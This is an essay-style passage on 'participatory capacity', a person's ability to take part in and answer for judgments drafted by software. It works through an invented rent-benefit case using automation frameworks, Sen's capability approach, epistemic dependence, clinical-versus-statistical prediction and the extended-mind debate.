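# Participatory capacity: keeping the ability to judge while relying on assistance

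## What it means to keep taking part in judgment

Participatory capacity is the ability of a person or group to take an effective part in forming, questioning and revising a judgment while a tool or adviser helps, and to answer for the result. People have always relied on advisers, manuals and instruments. Software that drafts whole decisions goes further, because it lets someone sign a judgment, possibly a very good one, that they did little to shape.

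A caseworker in a public benefits office might handle a woman's application for help with her rent, which the office pays when a household's income is below a limit. The woman's own wages are below it, but her brother sleeps at her flat three nights a week and sends her money every month. If he belongs to the household, their combined income is over the limit. Before the caseworker opens the file, the office's software has collected wage and bank records, put the brother in the household, added up the incomes and drafted a letter of refusal. The caseworker sees the letter, a summary of the file and a button to approve the letter, and she presses the button. A week later the applicant rings to ask why her brother counts, and the caseworker can give no answer beyond the wording of the letter.

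The example is invented, but *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes the same problem. A public agency classifies its cases faster than before, but later a caseworker cannot explain an eligibility decision.

The phrase "participatory capacity" has no settled definition. In civic contexts, it means residents' ability to take part in public processes such as consultations and planning meetings, and Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation is a standard reference. The idea of continuing to take part in one's own judgments while relying on assistance goes by several other names. Philosophers of responsibility write about answerability. A person is answerable for a judgment when she can give her own reasons for it and others may rightly ask her for them. Researchers who study work and automation write about deskilling, the loss of unaided skill through lack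 of practice. Yao uses the term capacity dissolution for cases where the outputs continue but the ability to explain, contest or repair them fades. Other writers speak of preserving judgment, and philosophers who hold that a notebook or a device can form part of a person's mind approach the subject through extended cognition. These terms do not all mean the same thing, and some of the disagreement in the field comes from treating them as interchangeable.

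### How software divides the work

A judgment is made in several steps, and an early one, such as framing the question, can fix the result well before anyone formally decides. In the rent case, the question is whether household income exceeds a limit. The caseworker did not choose that question. Legislators set the limit, and agency staff turned the word "household" into fields on a form. Yao points out that institutions translate their purposes into eligibility rules, labels and targets, and a system then operates within them.

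Selecting the evidence comes next. The software gathers payroll and bank records because it is connected to those databases, but neither contains the brother's lease on a room in another town. Someone then has to interpret the evidence. His monthly transfers could be his share of the bills, which would suggest a common household, or they could be loan repayments. The next step is to weigh whether to refuse, pay, or write to the applicant and ask where her brother lives. Finally, someone has to make the decision, give reasons for it, and revise it if the applicant replies with the lease.

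In this office the software selects and interprets the evidence, does most of the weighing, and writes the reasons. The decision is the caseworker's in the sense that no letter goes out until she approves it. But the whole case depends on whether the brother lives in the flat, and the software settled that two steps earlier, using records that could not have shown otherwise.

Engineers have long had a vocabulary for such divisions of labour. An early scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ten levels, from a task that a person does alone to one that a computer does alone. The benefits office sits around the middle of that scale, since the computer proposes and a human approves. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It splits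 the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

In the benefits office, acquisition and analysis are fully automatic. Selection is nearly so, because the software proposes one decision and no alternatives. The software posts the letter and closes the file only after the caseworker approves the decision. She can veto the decision before it is carried out, but she has no control over acquisition or analysis, where the software counted the brother as a member of the household.

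The four stages begin with information, so they leave out framing the question, and they include no separate stage for giving reasons or revising. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, though the framework is easy to misread as saying that people simply stop doing whatever the machine does. The caseworker who used to read payslips now reads summaries of them. Checking a summary for omissions is a different job from reading the originals, and probably a harder one, because nothing on the screen shows that a lease was never collected.

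### The judgments on the person's side

The four stages describe the work to be shared out. *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought* (Parsons, 2026) describes what the person has to do to stay in charge of that work. Parsons treats judgment as the management of commitments, meaning the assumptions, criteria and conclusions on which later reasoning builds. "The brother lives in the flat" is one such commitment. To judge is to decide which commitments to accept, reject, check, put off, revise or stand behind when the answer is uncertain. Parsons names eight judgments that recur when people think with AI. The right-hand column below applies them to the rent case, with a caseworker who has more room to act than the one above.

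| Judgment | What the person settles | In the rent case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Whether AI should come in at this point | She reads the application before opening any draft |
| Bound | What the AI may propose within the task | She asks for facts for and against the brother's residence, without a conclusion |
| Stabilise | Which proposals become fixed points for further reasoning | She marks "the brother lives there" as provisional |
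| Scrutinise | What needs checking, and in what way | She asks the applicant for his lease |
| Integrate | How to fit AI output to what she has already established | She keeps the table of incomes and rewrites the paragraph on the household |
| Limit | Which matters to keep away from AI altogether | She decides for herself whether the applicant is credible |
| Revise | How a change carries through to whatever depends on it | She takes out his income, recalculates and replaces the reasons |
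| Own | What she will endorse and answer for | She signs, and can tell the applicant why |

Several of these are similar, and Parsons distinguishes them. Bounding restricts what the AI does within a task the person has handed over, whereas limiting keeps the AI out of a matter entirely. A stabilised commitment is a working assumption, and a person may reason from it for an hour without being ready to defend it in public. Owning requires that readiness. A person scrutinises a proposal before taking it up and revises afterwards, when a change in one place has consequences in others.

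Parsons also describes how some of the judgments fail. People turn to AI first for every task, whatever the stakes. They write a vague request and then adjust their goal to fit whatever comes back. They check without knowing what they are checking for, or ask for a whole new draft when one assumption has changed. The failure that best fits the rent case is weak stabilising, in which a suggestion becomes binding although nobody adopted it. No one in the office concluded that the brother lived with his sister, but the draft treated him as a member of the household, and everything after that followed from this assumption.

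Parsons argues that a system can explain itself in detail and still weaken a person's judgment, if the explanation leaves them unable to examine and revise the underlying commitments. On this account, the conditions for responsibly taking up, checking, changing and owning commitments over time must be preserved. Parsons calls this cognitive integrity, which is roughly the same idea as participatory capacity.

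The list comes from a short workshop paper that reports no experiment, and Parsons does not claim that it is complete or that the judgments follow a fixed order. The suggestion that experts govern their commitments while novices let fluent output substitute for them is a hypothesis, but it could be tested by looking for the difference in prompt histories, successive versions of a document and annotations. The list suits a person who can choose whether to use a general-purpose assistant better than it suits the caseworker, who has no such choice. Her agency decided that the software would draft every file, and its managers and suppliers settled what the drafts would cover. So people she may never meet do the initiating, bounding and limiting, which is one reason to ask whether a group can share the capacity among its members.

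### Four things that assistance pulls apart

When people did all of this without software, the same person usually read the file, decided the case, could have decided the next one without help, and could explain the decision. With software, only one of these four things may be true of a person, as it is for each of the four people below.

An applicant with a simple claim and a single employer fills in the form at midnight and has a correct award by breakfast. She has *access to outcomes*, meaning that she receives a finished decision. But she has no authority over that decision, could not have worked out her entitlement herself, and has no way to examine the reasoning. She may not mind when the claim is simple and the decision is correct.

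When the server fails one morning, a newly hired caseworker still has the *final say*, the formal authority to approve or reject any result. But she receives no drafts, and she never learned to assess a file by hand. She also could not have defended the drafts she approved the day before.

Her colleague has twenty years in the job and the *unaided skill* to decide the rent case with a manual and a pencil. But the office has moved her to the post room, where she sees no drafts, signs nothing, and has nobody to tell when a refusal looks wrong.

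A trainee who cannot do the income calculation by hand and has no power to sign can still have *participatory capacity*. With the software open, she asks what the brother's transfers were for, gets his lease, has the finding on the household changed in the draft, and can explain the change to her team leader or the applicant. She has this capacity even though the file then sits in a backlog for two months and nobody has yet received a decision.

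The words *effective* and *while* in the definition matter most in the trainee's case. Her part was *effective* because her question could change the draft, and did. If she could only have objected in a comment box that no one read, she would not have been taking part. She did this *while* the assistance was running, and would have failed a test with the software switched off. Such a test measures unaided skill, an audit of error rates measures outcomes, and a count of rejected drafts measures how often people use their final say. Each may be worth knowing, but none directly measures whether people are still taking part in the judgments that go out under their names.

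The four may still be related. A person with no understanding of how household income works would find little in the draft to question. Yao gives the example of a physician, who need not do every calculation by hand but must understand enough to notice when a number is clinically implausible. Observation is needed to find out how much unaided skill participation requires, and in which parts of the work. The answer may well differ between a benefits office and a hospital.

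The definition also does not require people to take part in all seven steps, from framing to revising. The trainee lost nothing by leaving the arithmetic to the software, because nobody disputed it. The dispute was about the household, which she could examine herself. Participatory capacity is therefore a matter of degree, and the same person may have it for one file and lack it for the next, depending on which step determines the result. The definition does not specify how much of it people need.

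### Resource, capability and functioning

The trainee's ability is of a type described by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who judged how well a person's life is going by what she is able to do and to be. He thought that counting her possessions was too crude, and that asking whether she was content was unreliable because people in hard circumstances learn to expect little.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the terms with a bicycle. The bicycle is a resource, and cycling to work is a functioning, something a person actually does. Her capability is the set of functionings she can actually achieve, so it may include walking and taking the bus even on a day when she cycles. A bicycle provides no transport to someone without legs, even if she likes having it. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) compares two people who own identical bicycles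 but differ greatly in their ability to move about because one is disabled. In this tradition, "conversion factors" are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into a functioning.

Drafting software is a resource in this sense, and so is any panel that explains the draft. Suppose two benefits offices buy the same product. In one, a caseworker has half an hour for each file, can open the original records, and works for a manager who expects corrections. In the other, she has four minutes and a summary, and every draft she rejects counts against her at the end of the month. Both caseworkers have the same formal authority to reject a draft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has every right to vote and no one stopping her, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling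 station and has no transport. She has the formal freedom to vote but not the real freedom, and the caseworker with four minutes is in much the same position when she has the final say on a draft.

A capability also differs from its exercise, as Sen's contrast between fasting and starving shows. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be in the same nutritional state, but the one who fasts could eat. An assessment that recorded only calories would miss this difference. Similarly, if the caseworkers in both offices approve a routine file without looking into it, their conduct is identical. But only one of them could have opened the records and changed the draft, and that caseworker decided this file did not need it.

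Participatory capacity is therefore a capability. A caseworker has it if she can take part in the judgment when there is reason to, with the help still in place. If it were a functioning, she would have it only in the cases she worked through herself, and every use of help would count as a loss, even a sensible one. Having the resource is not enough, since the four-minute office has the same software as its neighbour but not the same capacity.

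The comparison with fasting is imperfect, however, because fasting mostly affects the person who chooses it, while the caseworker's choice whether to look affects the applicant. A caseworker who could have discovered the lease and did not bother is in one respect worse off than a colleague who never had the chance, because she is open to blame. Some roles carry a duty to use the capability as well as to have it, and the argument about answerability depends largely on how far that duty extends.

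Capabilities are also hard to measure, because an observer has to infer them and can see only functionings. Sen faced this problem with life expectancy, which records how long people live, not how long they are free to live. He still thought it a fair guide to that freedom, because nearly everyone who has the option of living longer takes it. Correction rates are a poorer guide to whether caseworkers can intervene, because people with ample opportunity to check a draft often have good reasons not to. A low rate could mean that caseworkers cannot intervene, that they do not care to, or that the software is usually right.

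### The capability model in symbols

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapted Sen's scheme into a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to assist someone. The notation is simple, and it makes the differences between the four people in the benefits office easier to state. For any one person:

- *x* stands for her resources, including information and any AI system she can use, and *X* for all the bundles of resources within her reach;
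- *c* stands for her personal characteristics, such as eyesight or the ability to read;
- *s* stands for the conditions of the society around her, such as its infrastructure and norms, which London and Heidari added to Sen's version;
- *f* is a pattern of use, one way of putting the resources to work, and *F* is the set of patterns open to her;
- *b* is the resulting list of functionings, the things she ends up doing and being.

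The central relation is *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). What a person achieves depends on what she has and on how she uses it, given who she is and where she lives. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* that she could bring about by some choice of *x* from *X* and *f* from *F*:

*Q* = { *b* ∈ *B* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *f* ∈ *F* and some *x* ∈ *X* }

where *B* contains all the functionings relevant to some life she might plausibly lead. *Q* describes her options before she chooses among them, which is the difference between fasting and starving in another form.

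For the caseworker, *x* includes the software, the records and the minutes available for each file, *c* includes her training, and *s* can include the rules and habits of the office. Approving the draft as it stands is one pattern of use, and asking the software for the evidence on the brother's residence and then writing to the applicant is another. She has participatory capacity when *Q*, with the software among her resources, contains at least one outcome in which she takes an effective part in the judgment and can answer for it. Her unaided skill depends on a different set, the one that remains when the software is removed from *X*. Having the final say is a rule of the office and so part of *s*, and she can keep it while *Q* shrinks. Access to outcomes belongs in the applicant's *b* and can be described without the caseworker's symbols.

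The "at least one outcome" condition is too weak. If the only way to correct a draft would get the caseworker fired, the correction is in *Q*, but few people would call it a real option. London and Heidari define a narrower set, *Q*\*, which keeps only outcomes that leave the person above a minimum level in certain basic capabilities, including bodily health and control over her environment. An intervention that would ruin her may be in *Q* but outside *Q*\*. Participatory capacity is better judged by *Q*\* than by *Q*, though *Q*\* still doesn't account for milder deterrents, such as the monthly count of rejected drafts.

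The model covers the moment of interaction and treats *c* as fixed. London and Heidari acknowledge that *c* can change over a longer period. In their example, a language learner repeatedly puts letters together to form words until the ability to read becomes one of her characteristics. The same should hold for a caseworker who keeps asking where the brother lives, and the reverse may hold for one who stops asking. Two caseworkers with the same *Q* today may have quite different ones in three years, and a single measurement will not show which of them is becoming less capable.

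Whether a smaller *Q* is bad is a separate question. In standard consumer theory, a shopper who loses every option except the one she would have picked anyway is exactly as well off as before. Sen replied that she has clearly lost freedom, and that how much freedom a person has is a different question from how much it matters to her well-being. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2020) makes a related point about how results come about. If a young woman called Natasha plans to go out for the evening and the authorities order her out of the house, Sen holds that they violate her freedom even though she does exactly what she had planned. Suppose the benefits software improves until every draft matches the decision a careful caseworker would have reached, and the agency tells its staff to approve them all. Participatory capacity in that office has fallen close to zero, while every applicant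 receives the right answer. Showing that anyone there has lost something worth keeping requires a further argument.

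## The view that relying on experts and tools is no loss

One can argue that nobody has lost anything worth keeping in an office where every draft is right and the staff approve them all. The applicants get their rent, and the caseworkers no longer do work that software does better. Someone who holds this view may concede that participatory capacity has shrunk there, but say that it only mattered as a way of getting decisions right. Or she may deny that it has shrunk, because the ability to judge now belongs to the caseworker and her software together. A person can accept either argument without the other. The first is older and has more evidence behind it.

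### Deferring to people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power stations are not safe enough. He can imagine what it would take to get the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to get it for all.

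Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose person A has good evidence for a proposition *p*, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A does. Then B is justified in believing *p*, even if B could never follow A's reasoning. Hardwig himself accepted relativity after failing to master first-year calculus. B's reasons are evidence that A did the necessary inquiry, but they do nothing to establish *p* itself. Learning that physicists have a good case for relativity, for example, doesn't make that case stronger. If B's kind of evidence did not count, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society found out more, which Hardwig thought absurd.

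Hardwig also claims that thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational than trusting others. Someone who insisted on intellectual independence in every field would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who trusted the right people. A patient who doubts his doctor can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them. He can raise an objection, but only someone with medical training can tell whether it is devastating. Hardwig concludes that the patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on the illness.

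He allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who stands to gain from the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from them. When the best experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend belief or settle the matter on grounds that he admits are not rational. Even a careful layperson will sometimes trust an impostor.

Experts also rely on one another in this way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and anyone who tried would have finished long after the result was obsolete. Hardwig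 concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community of researchers knows it.

Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the rent case, unlike the physicists' case, nobody along the chain had good evidence of where the brother lives. By Hardwig's standard, the caseworker who approved the draft had no basis for trusting it on that point. A defender of the software can answer that she doesn't need a person at the end of the chain if she knows how often such conclusions turn out right, even if she has no idea how the software reached this one.

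### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have compiled track records of this sort for seventy years. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a researcher and practising therapist, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He gathered about twenty studies in which a trained professional and a simple formula both predicted an outcome that was later known, such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. The professional weighed the information mentally, while the formula combined it by a fixed rule. In nearly all the studies, the formula did as well or better.

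William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The remaining studies, often the largest group, were roughly ties. Clinicians' experience did not close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that human judgment is especially useful in interviews.

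The usual explanation is that a formula gives the same file the same answer every time, whereas a clinician weighs the facts differently depending on mood, fatigue and whichever detail happened to be vivid. The best-known exception comes from Meehl. A formula might predict with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The brother's lease is likewise a decisive fact that the software's inputs leave out. But people who are free to override a formula tend to think they have found such facts too often, and many of their exceptions turn out to be mistakes.

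These studies depended on outcomes that everyone could check later, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. Whether the brother belongs to the household is a matter of interpretation, and no later event reveals the answer. A formula can apply an interpretation consistently after somebody has chosen it, but its record on parole is no evidence that it would choose well.

Meehl compared people with formulas, whereas most offices combine the two. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to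 outperform the person when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

Those experiments tested systems that are now several generations old, so their average result is out of date, but the pattern behind it may matter more now than it did then. If it still holds, adding a person will lower the quality of decisions on every task where software comes to outperform people. A more recent paper, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), describes the main failure of human-AI teams as the opposite of the clinician's, with people accepting the output automatically. Such a reviewer has little effect on the decision, good or bad.

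### When a second look makes things worse

Whether a human check improves decisions depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils by changing them. Over *N* cases she removes *c* · *e* · *N* errors and adds *f* · (1 − *e*) · *N* new ones. Review therefore helps only when

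*c* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*)

which is the same as saying that *e* must be greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*).

In this example, where all the figures are invented, a reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. The table shows the effect of her review on 1,000 cases at three levels of software quality.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
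|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| About 1.6% (break-even) | 16.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The reviewer is equally good at her job in all three rows. At an error rate of 1%, there are only ten errors for her to correct and nearly a thousand correct decisions she could wrongly change, so her rare mistakes outnumber her corrections. An agency that kept her on because it believed a human check can do no harm would refuse rent money to people who should have received it, or pay people who should not have.

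The conclusion is less general than it looks, because the inequality gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the software's errors are all wrongful refusals, the reviewer's are all wrongful payments, and the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times worse. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer then prevents 30 units of harm and causes 9.9, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.3%.

She also does not have to review every file. If the software can pick out 100 doubtful files that contain eight of its ten errors, and she reviews only those, she corrects 4.8 errors and introduces 0.9 new ones, leaving the agency with about six errors instead of ten. So the argument from outcomes is compatible with a good deal of human judgment, as long as people apply it to the files most likely to contain errors.

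A more serious difficulty is finding out what *e* is. If auditors check decisions against the same records that the software used, they will approve the refusal in the rent case. Suppose they report an error rate of 1%, but the true rate, counting the missing leases, is 3%. The reported rate would justify abolishing review, even though at the true rate the reviewer would bring 30 errors down to about 22, if she catches the hidden errors as often as the others. The agency can learn the true rate only from people who can look beyond the software's records and decide cases for themselves. An argument for doing without human judgment therefore depends on having some of these people, though the agency need not employ many.

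### The notebook and the mind

The other argument, which doesn't rest on error rates, is that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape ninety degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button to check whether a shape fits, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant did the rotating, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

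They then extend the claim from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry functions for him as memory does for her.

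They name four features that make the notebook such a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses what he reads, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it earlier. They consider the last condition debatable. By these standards, an ordinary person's use of the internet probably fails on several counts, though a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs.

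If this is right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga under anaesthetic. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of such a system lowers competence, just as removing part of the brain would. They take seriously the objection that real thinking must be portable, a set of abilities that a person can bring to any task wherever she is. They answer that what matters is whether she can count on the resource. People regularly lose the use of their brains when asleep or drunk, and an engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt can count on it well enough.

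Later theorists dropped the requirement that a tool should do something a brain could do. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes this second wave of theories, in which a tool may complement the brain, and the resulting thinking would not be the same without it. That fits software that can go through three years of bank records in a second. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, consider someone who could manage without the tool. They imagine that Inga, whose memory is perfectly good, also starts using a notebook. If it guides her as Otto's guides him, they see no reason to count his use as extended thinking but not hers. On this account, whether a person could manage alone doesn't settle whether they and the tool are thinking together.

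### People whose judgment depends on a device

The most obvious objection to testing people without their tools comes from disability. A blind caseworker uses software that reads files aloud. With it, she can ask about the brother, find the gap in the records and defend her decision. A manager who tested her without it would learn nothing about her judgment, because she couldn't read the file.

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, apply the idea to moral life. They count someone as a moral agent if she can choose freely, deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and find the motivation and ability to act on her conclusion. Their examples use hypothetical devices, though much of the technology exists. Riku wants to take other people's feelings into account, but he has difficulty reading their emotions and often fails to notice that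 he has upset someone. With a helmet that picks up facial expression and tone of voice, he can consider those feelings and deliberate about what he owes to others in a whole class of situations where he could not before. Lisa, who is depressed, knows what she should do but cannot get herself to start. A device that tracks her moods and gives her a chemical boost at the right moment might help, although Telakivi and colleagues are less confident about supplying motivation than about supplying information.

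Taking the helmet away from Riku would be a serious matter whether or not it is part of his mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting an AI system someone reasons with, even if the system is only scaffolding, requires a justification in proportion to what the disruption cuts off. Whether someone's reliance is an extension of her thinking, a useful support or a harmful dependency depends on evidence, and the user often has evidence that the institution lacks.

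Telakivi and colleagues also describe devices that do damage. Reko is a busy father whose digital assistant plans his days and drafts his messages, until he feels that his choices come from the device. Jari buys a memory aid that starts giving him vivid memories of events that never happened, and he reasons about his obligations to people based on them. Telakivi and colleagues note that most people would say Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but that Reko was already one and his assistant is getting in the way. They think this difference in intuitions can be justified. If certain capacities make someone a moral agent, then something is part of the agent if it helps supply those capacities, but not if it suppresses them.

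That is a reasonable way to draw the line, but it weakens the no-loss view. One has to know that a device supports a person's deliberation before counting it as part of her, so calling it part of her cannot show that it supports her deliberation. The helmet gives Riku a piece of evidence, that a friend looks upset, and he still has to work out what to do. He can also ask the friend. The software in the rent case gives the caseworker a conclusion and leaves her only a button to press. Disability gives a good reason not to judge either of them with the device switched off, but it is still necessary to look at what each of them can do with it on.

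### Trusting the notebook and questioning it

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, which is part of what makes it resemble memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that nobody should endorse a language model's output automatically. Someone who uses such a model well therefore does not meet the original conditions for extending her mind, and is instead consulting a source. This is a problem for the no-loss view. The drafts may be part of the caseworker's thinking if she trusts them as Otto trusts his notebook, but then she has stopped questioning them. If she does question them, they look like outside advice, and it is no longer clear that she and the software share the ability to judge.

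One solution is to weaken the condition of automatic endorsement to provisional trust, as Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026) do in *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*. Within suitable limits, a person accepts the output as credible without checking every claim but remains ready to overrule it, much as people treat their own memories. A case in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* independently supports this change. A man called Dotto never trusts the names that come to him when he sees a face, although they are always correct. It would be strange to say that his memory for names is not part of his mind. If it is part of his mind even though he distrusts it, automatic endorsement cannot be essential.

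Provisional trust seems to describe good practice correctly, but it depends on the person knowing when to withdraw it. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who follows her navigation app without question as long as everything seems to be going well. She realizes something is wrong when she reaches a closed road. The caseworker gets no such signal when a draft wrongly counts the brother. Ayodele and colleagues accept that working well with AI therefore typically depends on what a person can do alone, though they allow that with careful teaching, help can sometimes come first and understanding later. So although unaided knowledge was dismissed as a test of the capacity, it is still one of the things that make the capacity possible.

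The condition about past endorsement also deserves more attention than Clark and Chalmers gave it. Otto can trust his notebook because he checked the entry when he wrote it. The sentence that puts the brother in the household was new when it appeared on the caseworker's screen, and a supplier could change the software overnight so that next week's drafts treat brothers differently. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto's who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and they say that he believes the museum is there. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who has absorbed the draft believes that the brother lives with his sister. The belief may be hers in every sense that interests them, but she still can't defend it when the applicant rings.

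Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, trace the difficulty to the theory's having been made for passive tools such as notebooks. Otto's notebook has no purposes of its own, so the more smoothly it works, the more completely it serves him. They contrast it with a smart tennis racket that corrects a player's swing as she makes it. The racket may feel natural in her hand, but it anticipates what she is trying to do and alters it on a scale she doesn't notice, so smoothness is no longer a sign that she is in charge.

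Whether a tool extends a person's mind may also depend on who starts the exchange. Smart and colleagues built a chatbot called Digital Andy by linking a language model to a database of Clark's published work, and asked whether the database was part of the chatbot's mind. They concluded that it was not, because a separate program ran the searches and gave the model the results. The published text attributes this reasoning to its lead author, Paul Smart, and says that the others do not all agree about how much it matters. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's remark that thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". In the benefits office, the software handles the case and prompts the caseworker only for an approval, so it would be easier to describe her as a component of its routine than to describe it as an extension of her mind. The trainee who asks the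 software what the brother's transfers were for is much closer to Otto, because the trainee chooses to consult it.

Clark's response to generative AI is more cautious than the notebook case might suggest. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the person who delegates it. *Doom Researching* distinguishes using AI to fetch a reference from using it to decide which questions matter and what to conclude. Anyone who recommends such habits accepts that some ways of relying on a tool involve a loss, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which ones.

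### The experience machine

The objections so far concern whether the decisions are good and whose they are. Someone might accept the no-loss view on both points and still object that people want to do things, not only to have them done. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give anyone any experience. A person floating in a tank would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody manufactured.

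The most direct reply is that nothing in the benefits office is an illusion, since the rent really is paid. Nozick anticipated this reply and imagined a "result machine" that would bring about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about. He found that disturbing too, because the machine would be living people's lives for them. The result machine is a much closer match than the experience machine for software that drafts every decision correctly.

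Defenders of reliance can question the intuition against plugging into Nozick's machine. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. Nearly half chose to stay in the version that told them nothing about their life outside it. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to change. Defenders can also point out that Nozick asked about a whole life. Few people consider adding up household incomes part of living for themselves, and a caseworker who hands that task over has more time for what she does consider part of it. Hardwig had similarly said that he could choose where to be intellectually independent, so long as he did not try to be independent everywhere.

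The argument from outcomes seems right about any single task but is less convincing about all of them together, because it sets no limit on how much to delegate. Each act of delegation may be sensible and leave most of a person's life untouched, but someone who delegates a thousand times on those grounds may still end up with something like Nozick's result machine.

### What choosing is good for

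T. M. Scanlon sorts the tasks by distinguishing three reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on one's own choice in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Choosing has *instrumental* value because people often know best what will satisfy them, as when they order in a restaurant. It has *representative* value when the result is meant to express the person who chose it. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself. She would probably pick something she liked better, but it would not mean the same thing. Choosing has *symbolic* value where adults normally decide a matter for themselves, because someone who may not do so has reason to feel that others think her incompetent.

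Instrumental value offers the caseworker little protection. Her choices have it only while they improve the result, and in the invented figures they no longer did once the software's error rate fell below 1.6%. Representative value offers her even less. A decision about a stranger's rent should not express the official's taste, and legislators write eligibility rules partly to prevent that.

Decisions about one's own life are different. Someone might ask an assistant what to say at her father's funeral, or whether to leave her husband. A result that is better by some outside standard can be worse for her, because the words or the decision were supposed to come from her. Help does not always prevent that. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a speaker who is searching for a word to describe Gilles Deleuze's prose. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it because it is what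 she had been trying to say. The opinion was already hers, and she could have rejected the word. If the colleague had also supplied the opinion, it would be harder to say what the speaker had contributed.

Symbolic value does apply to the caseworker. When an agency instructs a woman with twenty years in the job to approve every draft, it signals that it no longer values her judgment. A defender can reply that the instruction need not be an insult, because nobody takes offence at being told to use a calculator, and if the software is better than everyone, the instruction singles no one out. That reply is fair if the agency has good evidence about the error rate and has shared it with staff, but poor if the agency is only saving money.

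Scanlon's three values all concern people who want to choose. The applicant who calls about her brother wants someone to tell her why he counts, and to change the decision if the reason is bad. She has not asked to make the decision herself, and she may not care who does.

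## The view that judgment is formed by practising it

Many writers on education and ethics hold that people learn to judge by judging, and keep the ability only while they use it. The caseworker with twenty years' experience could answer the applicant's question about her brother because she had worked through thousands of files herself. When she retires, her successor may be someone who has only ever approved drafts. If these writers are right, nobody in the office gets better at judging households by receiving correct decisions, even though those decisions get applicants' rent paid.

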